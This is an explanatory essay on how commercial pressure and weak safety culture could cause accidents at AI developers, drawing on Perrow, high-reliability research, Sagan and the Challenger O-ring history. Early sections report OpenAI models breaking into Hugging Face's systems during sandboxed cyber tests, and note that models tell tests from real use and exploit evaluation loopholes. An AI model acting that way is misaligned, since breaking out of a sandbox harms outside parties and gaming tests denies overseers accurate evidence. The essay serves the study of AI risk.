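# How commercial pressure and weak safety culture could cause catastrophic accidents at AI developers

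## What is an organisational accident, and what could one look like at an AI developer?

An organisational accident is one caused largely by how an organisation sets goals, divides work, spends money and handles warnings. Researchers developed the idea to explain disasters in nuclear power, chemical processing, shipping and spaceflight, where one person's mistake rarely explained what happened. Writers on AI safety have since applied it to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry that a company rushing to ship products and earn revenue could let its safeguards weaken until a serious accident happens, even though nobody there intended harm.

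No AI accident so far has been a catastrophe, in the sense of devastating harm to very large numbers of people. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, but Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited.

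### The language of accidents

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for employers, defines an accident as an event that results in injury or ill health, and a near miss as an event that harms nobody but could have. It defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm, and risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity.

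"Incident" is more confusing because its definitions conflict. The Health and Safety Executive uses the word only for near misses and dangerous conditions, whereas OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one. In everyday use the word has both meanings, so when a company announces an "incident", readers can't tell from the word alone whether anyone was harmed.

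Accidents also differ from deliberate misuse. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a paper on engineering failures, uses a definition under which an accident is undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". A company can therefore foresee an accident, even publish research about it, and still have it. The definition excludes intentional harm, so a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious code is misusing it, not causing an accident. The distinction is less clear when a company releases a model that it wrongly believes to be safe and a criminal then exploits it, because the criminal intends the harm but the company made a mistake in releasing the model.

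Investigators distinguish an accident's immediate cause from its underlying and root causes. When a man slips on a patch of oil, the oil is the immediate cause. The Health and Safety Executive would then look for deeper causes, starting with poor maintenance, then missing supervision, then managers with no commitment to safety. It lists excessive production pressure among the underlying causes of accidents, which it describes as pressure to meet deadlines, output or revenue targets that makes safety work look like an obstacle. It considers root causes to be almost always failures of management, planning or organisation.

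*Achieving a safe culture*, by the psychologist James Reason (1998), distinguishes organisational accidents from individual ones. In an individual accident, a person or small group often both causes the harm and suffers it, and the damage does not spread far. An organisational accident has many causes, involves people at several levels of a company, and can devastate outsiders. Such accidents are rare because they happen in systems with many layers of protection, such as automatic shutdowns, alarms, physical barriers, written procedures and trained operators. Reason pictured these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. Some holes are errors and violations by the people running the system, and these open and close quickly. Others are gaps left by designers or managers, and these may go unnoticed for years.

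Reason argued that culture matters because safeguards are scattered across the whole organisation, so only an equally widespread influence can weaken all of them together. As a made-up example, if three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a company-wide habit of putting off repairs disables all three at once one time in a thousand, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the danger is roughly a thousand times greater. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not help.

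Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how people in an organisation act when safety conflicts with other goals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 definition asks that safety issues at nuclear plants receive "the attention warranted by their significance", which Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, dismissed as an ideal with no means of reaching it. A more usable test is what an organisation does about the weaknesses it already knows of. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later conceded that there was no excuse for not putting the books first, but something else had always seemed more pressing.

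### Inside a frontier developer

A general-purpose model learns its behaviour from data, rather than following rules that engineers write line by line. Engineers build a network of simple processing units and feed it vast amounts of text, images or other data. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. Further training then refines the model for particular tasks. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from over 100 experts. Even the developers of these systems still poorly understand their inner workings.

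Developers therefore find out what a model can do largely by testing it. Staff set it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and measure how well it does. Increasingly they test agents, which are models that act on computers with limited human oversight. For hazardous tests, a developer uses a sandbox, an environment isolated from the public internet and the company's own systems. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. This was reasonable, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. But safety then depends more on the sandbox. A model can also be dangerous without being on sale, and one of the models in those tests was for internal research only.

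When releasing a model, some companies keep the weights and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the weights and cannot recall the model afterwards. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. When they made their assessment, most such commitments were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law.

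### The organisational-risk argument

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety argue for treating AI developers as accident-prone organisations. They sort catastrophic risks by source: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states to cut corners, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control.

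Their account of accidents begins with disasters in which competition played little part. The space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people. The Chernobyl reactor was also a state project. Nuclear engineers work from well-established theory and test their components to extremes, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory and their industry's standards are far less stringent. New abilities can appear during training without warning, and flaws can stay hidden for a long time. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

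Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that developers cannot eliminate accidents and should concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. They think how an organisation is run makes a large difference, because some operators of aircraft carriers, nuclear reactors and air traffic control systems avoid disaster. They attribute this to habits such as studying every near miss, questioning assumptions and layering different defences. They also warn against "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety or presents work that makes models more capable as safety research.

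A list of disasters cannot show how often such organisations fail, and this one is an awkward fit for an argument that blames profit. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss "profits over safety" under competition elsewhere in the paper, and insist that catastrophes occur even when competitive pressure is low. Their description of Challenger suggests how the two ideas connect. They blame a launch culture in which keeping up the pace of flights came to matter more than safety. NASA had no urgent need to beat a rival, but production pressure can come from a schedule or a government ministry as well as from a market, and NASA had a schedule to keep.

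One of their AI examples is small enough to follow from start to finish. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. People chose the best of several samples of its text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training rewarded GPT-2 for text that the second model scored highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug which flipped the sign of the reward, so that GPT-2 now pursued the lowest scores. That would usually produce gibberish. The same bug, however, also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the combined result was fluent text with the opposite aim. The human raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit writing very low. GPT-2 quickly learned to produce nothing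 else, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. (Hendrycks and colleagues call the output "hate-filled" as well, but the original account mentions only sexually explicit text.)

The immediate cause was a coding error. Two other conditions contributed: the training ran overnight while everyone in charge was asleep, and the raters had no way to stop it. Both the paper and its companion post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggest a remedy from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line. The raters lacked what safety specialists call stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, test or release. Neither account mentions a deadline or a commercial motive, so the episode is evidence of weak safeguards but not of whether commercial pressure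 weakens them. GPT-2 could only write text, whereas an agent with the same inverted goal and access to computers could have acted on that goal all night.

### What an AI accident might look like

Loss of control during testing is the accident that AI researchers discuss most. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The Hugging Face break-in happened five months later, and observers described it to Booth as the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. It does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because OpenAI detected the activity and investigated. However, their February judgement relied on evidence from before December 2025, so it may not apply to later systems.

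A model's weights could also be leaked or stolen. They are computer files, so anyone who obtains them can copy them. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. A developer that failed to secure a dangerous model has had an accident, much as the Sverdlovsk laboratory had, even if a thief took the model on purpose.

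A company might also release a model whose dangers its tests had missed. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2025, several developers released new models with added safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

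Finally, some researchers deliberately create dangerous capabilities in order to study them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to "gain-of-function" work in virology, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how it might evolve. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers deliberately made the kind of reversal that had happened by accident with GPT-2. They took a program for designing medicines and rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the program had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The fear is that a similar experiment on a far more capable model would produce something much worse than its designers expected, in a laboratory that had not prepared to contain it.

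### The claim in four steps

The claim that putting profit first could lead an AI developer into catastrophe has four parts:

1. Commercial pressure weakens a developer's safeguards.
2. Weakened safeguards let through accidents that sound ones would have stopped.
3. An accident at an AI developer can be a catastrophe.
4. Better organisation would prevent such accidents, or keep them small.

Each step of the argument could be wrong independently of the others. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, though this is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. If that pressure does little to weaken safeguards, accidents could still happen, but they might be just as common at a charity or a government laboratory. If AI accidents could never grow beyond the scale of an ordinary data breach, they would be a matter of product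 safety and computer security, which existing laws might handle. The third step, that accidents could become catastrophic, has the least direct evidence because no such catastrophe has occurred, and it depends on what future models will be able to do.

Figures from aviation suggest that good organisation can reduce accidents. According to James Reason, a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 varied 42-fold between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. Reason credited most of the gap to safety culture but did not separate its effect from that of national and company wealth. If even well-run organisations cannot operate some technologies safely, reforming AI developers would not be enough, and the remaining option would be to hold back from building certain systems.

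"Profit over safety" can mean that managers recognise a danger, work out what removing it would cost, and knowingly decide not to spend the money. It can also mean that safeguards erode through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, without anyone choosing that outcome. This happens partly through what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a standard come to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

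Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate drift with a story about an invented AI company. Its chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives reply that competitors do less and that better safeguards are on the way, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After release, a hacker uses the model in a failed attack on a bank, and the company fixes only the weakness that the hacker exploited. When the officer asks to delay the following model, the chief executive says things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, a more agreeable successor approves the plans, and terrorists use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

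Nobody in the story weighs money against lives, but the executives hear the warning twice, so they cannot plead ignorance. Real cases may be just as mixed. The right remedy depends on whether managers knowingly accept a danger or underestimate it. Heavy fines and legal liability can change the decision of a manager who knows the danger and is weighing it against money. They have much less effect on executives who sincerely believe the danger is small because the last release went well.

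## Can complex organisations avoid serious accidents?

Accident researchers have argued about this since the 1980s. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies will eventually produce serious accidents however well people run them. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, found remarkably few accidents, and tried to work out why. If Perrow is right about a technology, better management can only delay a serious accident, and the safest choice may be not to build the technology.

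### Normal accident theory

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his own theory, starts from the fact that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes. Designers add backups and alarms, which deal with most single failures. But sometimes two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, which gets past the backups and confuses the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it happens very rarely.

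Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. A chemical plant is complex in this sense if it uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. Other signs are feedback loops, indirect measurements, and a poor understanding of the underlying process. On an assembly line, by contrast, interactions are linear, so a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

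The other property is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow one another in a fixed order without delay, and the only backups are those that designers put there in advance. A failure can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow combined the two properties in a grid, from which these are some of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
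|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

System accidents threaten the complex, tightly coupled systems in the top right-hand cell. A dam can fail disastrously, but usually because one component gave way, a kind of failure that engineers can understand and often prevent. A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent lecturer and reverse a bad decision. Perrow recommended abandoning, sharply scaling back or redesigning complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

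More safeguards may not help, because each adds parts and connections that can fail and makes the system harder to understand. Perrow also doubted that an organisation could combine the central control that tight coupling requires with the local control that complexity requires. He thought control had to be central because responses must be quick and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but also local because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults.

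### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

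The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the plant had no instrument showing how much water covered the reactor core. Operators judged this from the water level in another vessel, the pressuriser, which was misleadingly high. Following their training, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The Department of Energy puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

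Perrow counted four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. One was in a newly installed safety device. The other three had all happened before, so a company that studied its near misses would have had a chance to fix them. That makes the accident weaker evidence for his theory than it first appears. The plant was also badly run. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, and a maintenance tag had covered one of the indicator lights for the emergency water supply. Perrow accepted that the company hadn't tried very hard to prevent accidents, but maintained that one would have happened eventually even if it had. This accident can't show whether he was right about that, because the company was careless.

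Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. He did not regard Challenger, Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, as system accidents, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In his account, a system accident can happen without production pressure, but such pressure makes small failures more frequent and so gives them more chances to combine.

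A catastrophe also takes bad luck. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They did less harm because other conditions were missing, such as an unfavourable wind or a large population nearby. A company can therefore go many years without a catastrophe while running much the same risks as a company that has had one.

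### The high-reliability reply

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) accepted that Perrow's view seemed well grounded, but pointed to a few organisations that did not fit it. The three researchers were studying air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Such organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, became known as high-reliability organisations.

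Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. Young and largely inexperienced crews land jets on a short, moving deck, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. For each landing, sailors must adjust four engines that control the arresting cables to suit the aircraft's weight. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the USS Enterprise this way 250,000 times, requiring about a million adjustments, without a recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that crews across the entire fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

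Rochlin and his colleagues attributed this record partly to constant training and partly to people checking one another's work. Up to a dozen people might listen in as the crew set the cables, alert for anything unusual. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and would not be punished for being wrong. This partly answers Perrow's doubt about central and local control, because the Navy kept a strict hierarchy but let authority pass to whoever was closest to the danger.

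It was also expensive. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparations, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this kind of research into five principles, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** treat small anomalies and near misses as warnings, and welcome bad news.
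- **Reluctance to simplify:** do not dismiss a strange event as a familiar, harmless one, as NASA managers did when foam struck the space shuttle Columbia.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** make sure that senior managers know what is happening on the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience:** be able to keep essential functions going, and recover, when something breaks.
- **Deference to expertise:** let the people who know most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

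*High reliability organizations* also criticises this list for leaving out the need for top managers to give safety a high priority when it competes with cost and profit, and for a safety executive who is independent of production. For a company under commercial pressure, these may matter more than anything on the list.

The lack of a comparison group is also a basic weakness of the research. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then looked at their habits. Nobody can therefore tell whether those habits caused the good records or whether accident-prone organisations had them too.

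### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which looks like a success for the high-reliability school. But Sagan reports in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz, that his research found many more near-accidents than anyone had previously recognised.

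Several incidents occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a previously scheduled test flight. Nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might learn of the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October, air defence commanders heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When nothing exploded, they discovered that a radar operator had loaded a tape simulating an attack.

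Sagan was at least as troubled that the military did not change the relevant procedures afterwards, and that it repeated some of the same dangerous operations during an alert in 1973. He attributed this to conflicting interests inside the organisation. Leaders prefer to blame a junior operator, because it protects them and is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes. A strong shared culture, which the high-reliability school recommends, can make matters worse if it leads people to protect the organisation's reputation and dismiss critics.

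Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, but in his final judgement the military commands had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. The near misses do show that the military was less safe than its clean record implied, but they can't show that an accidental detonation was bound to happen, because neither theory predicts how many near misses to expect.

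### Safeguards that fail together

In November 1961, a motor overheated at a relay station, and Strategic Air Command lost contact with both its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and the air defence headquarters in Colorado. Its several lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through that station. Because a simultaneous failure looked like the start of an attack, bomber crews across the United States started their engines.

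A B-52 bomber circled near Thule and confirmed by radio that the base was intact. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons, and if it had crashed and they had gone off, the explosion would have looked like proof of a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody at headquarters had imagined this. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty did crash near the base, without a nuclear explosion.

Even when only a small share of failures have a common cause, layers of defence protect much less than they appear to. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That shared cause occurs one time in a hundred. Each safeguard also fails by itself nine times in a hundred, so the chance that all three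 fail together from separate causes is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007. The total chance that all three fail together is therefore about 0.01 + 0.0007 = 0.0107, or one in 93.

The system is now almost eleven times as dangerous, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Halving the share of failures due to the common cause would improve the odds to about one in 171, whereas adding a fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause would improve them only to about one in 99. In a company, the common cause might be a budget cut or a launch date that affects every safety team at once.

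### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

These calculations assume that accidents happen when safeguards fail. Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools wrongly assume this too and confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, so a system can be unsafe even when all its components are perfectly reliable.

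NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because the designers overlooked how its legs, software and engines would interact, although each worked correctly. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief burst of spurious signals, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as specified, and switched off the engines. Running three copies of the software would not have helped, because all three would have done the same.

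Leveson and colleagues therefore rank backups among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. That means the system isn't tightly coupled, which undermines its use as evidence against Perrow. The example also undermines Perrow's grid, because he gave each industry a single position even though engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular system.

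They also doubt that the habits of high-reliability organisations will work everywhere. The organisations in the original studies had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations and changed their technology slowly. Safety was often their main purpose, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime could cancel flights in bad weather. A company that competes by innovating has none of these advantages. This is one reason to question whether practices from nuclear power would suit frontier developers.

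Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the systems view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that a model's scores on safety or alignment tests describe one component, whereas harm depends on how the model interacts with software, users, managers and incentives. They also criticise Reason's Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random. That is a fair criticism of the picture of slices and holes, but less fair to Reason, who argued that a poor culture can open holes in every layer.

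### Organisations that became safer

The US Navy has operated submarines for long enough to compare its safety record before and after it introduced a programme called SUBSAFE. In April 1963 the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not bring the submarine back to the surface. It responded with SUBSAFE, which aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in.

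Shipyards must keep documentary evidence of the materials, work and tests for every part that affects those two things, and auditors check it. The Navy also divides authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement. Only separate engineering authorities can do that, and another office checks that everyone has complied.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It had lost only one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Most of the 16 were older diesel-electric boats, so some of the improvement must be due to better technology rather than SUBSAFE. Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would probably not have saved the Scorpion.

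The programme does not cover every kind of accident either. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, partly blames crew members for not questioning their commanding officer, and describes a high-reliability culture breaking down within hours.

AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, from a US government health agency, describes hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions, which makes them a harder test. Many hospitals have tried to copy high-reliability organisations. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff to prevent errors, reformed its investigations and shared the lessons from them. It reported that serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient care. Genesis Health System, an Iowa-based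 hospital group, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over eight or nine years.

A serious safety event here means a departure from the normal standard of care that causes a patient more than minor or brief harm. Hospital staff decide what counts as a departure, so the numbers can fall because their judgement changes. Cincinnati compared itself only with its own past, which can't show how much it would have improved anyway. Hospitals whose programmes failed also have less reason to publish. Even if the figures are right, the changes took years, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

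This evidence does not refute Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but the claim is less important than it sounds, because any risk above zero will produce an accident if an operation continues for long enough. An accident every ten years and one every thousand years are both inevitable in this sense, but the lower rate is much safer. The submarine and hospital records suggest that organisations can make accidents rarer, particularly when they concentrate on a few well-defined kinds of failure.

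### Where AI development belongs on the grid

The stages of AI development belong in different places on Perrow's grid, because some are more tightly coupled than others. Training a model mostly belongs with research and development firms, which he classed as complex but loosely coupled. Engineers poorly understand a model's inner workings and follow its progress through indirect measurements, which are both signs of complexity. But they can usually pause a training run or return to an earlier saved copy, and doing so mainly causes delay. OpenAI's reversed reward for GPT-2 resembled a small system accident, because two effects of one bug combined in a way nobody expected, but it only spoiled a training run. Coupling becomes much tighter if a model can act on outside computer systems while it trains.

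Agents in testing are complex and tightly coupled systems, like nuclear plants, unless the developer takes steps to reduce the complexity or the coupling. An agent can try many routes through software that many different people wrote, so testers cannot list every interaction in advance. It can also act faster than a person can read its log. The sandbox is the kind of designed-in buffer that Perrow associated with tight coupling, and if it fails, there may be nothing else to stop the agent. A developer can add slack by physically disconnecting the test computers from outside networks, or by making the agent wait for approval before risky actions. Both make testing slower and less convenient, so a company in a hurry has a reason to avoid them.

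Public release is complex too, because customers connect a model to software and use it for purposes its developer never sees. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can withdraw the model or restore an older version, so the coupling is fairly loose. However, thousands of products may depend on the same model, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once. Coupling also tightens when customers let agents act without human approval, which the developer may have little control over.

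A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Perrow did not include irreversibility among his signs of tight coupling, but it has a similar effect because it removes the chance to correct a mistake. The developer's only slack is the time before publication, when it can test the model and decide not to release it.

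## How do careful people come to accept growing risk?

NASA could call off a space shuttle launch at any point until the boosters lit, and it held several levels of formal review to check that each shuttle was ready. Challenger passed every review, but on 28 January 1986 a joint in one of its booster rockets failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had first seen damage in a joint of this kind more than four years earlier.

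The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the launch decision appeared ten years after the accident, concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had examined the damage repeatedly and each time found reasons to accept it. She developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her argument, this normalisation grew out of a culture of production pressure, allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following. Rule-following is on that list because NASA accepted the damage through its official reviews.

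### The damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced the trouble back to 1977. A test that year showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when it should have closed, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the effect unimportant, and the design stayed. The commission's history of the next few years includes these episodes:

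| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second shuttle flight | Nobody reported it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring could not be relied on once the joint opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
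| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | They accepted some erosion, having calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the first ring in four joints on the coldest flight so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but . . . acceptable" |
| April 1985 flight | One ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

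At first, NASA treated any O-ring erosion as a departure from the design. By 1984 it was asking whether erosion would stay below a laboratory limit, and by 1985 it often asked whether it had seen similar damage before. This last standard loosened over time, because every damaged ring that came back from a safe flight widened the range of damage NASA had seen.

The ring that lost 0.171 inches should have discredited the calculated maximum of 0.090. Managers instead blamed the air-pressure test used to check the seals. They thought it had been too gentle to expose a bad seal, so they raised the pressure. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from both organisations admitted knowing that the test could cause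 the damage.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and the company set up a team to fix the joint. In October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" because colleagues kept delaying the team's work. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to clear problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a member of the team, wrote a request to close the joint problem, giving 17 reasons, although nobody had fixed it. He told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew. Marshall's managers later called the entry a mistake.

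### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was well below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. In laboratory tests, a ring had taken 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

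Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, where one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague objected, but four managers reversed the recommendation. One of their reasons was that the backup ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had formally stopped counting on the backup in 1982.

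Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that on the evening before the launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. The data were too thin to prove whether a cold joint would hold. That uncertainty would normally have stopped the launch, but with the burden of proof reversed, it allowed the launch to go ahead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked that the engineers could never have proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them held the next morning.

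The full flight data would have helped the engineers. The managers compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged, and one of those had taken place at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make no difference. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that rings in the joints between booster segments, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger at about 31°F, had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been only about 1 in 300.

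The commission asked the launch director and three other senior officials whether they had known that Thiokol objected, and none had. Vaughan calls this kind of failure structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who decide, without anyone hiding it. In February 1985, for instance, an 18-page analysis mentioned the effect of cold, but by the top-level review it had been reduced to a one-page chart that left this out. Marshall also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it with the office that tracked anomalies across the shuttle programme.

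Some of the silence is harder to blame on the organisation's structure. Shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy said the matter belonged to his own level of management and had been resolved, but the commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems internal.

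### What 24 safe flights could prove

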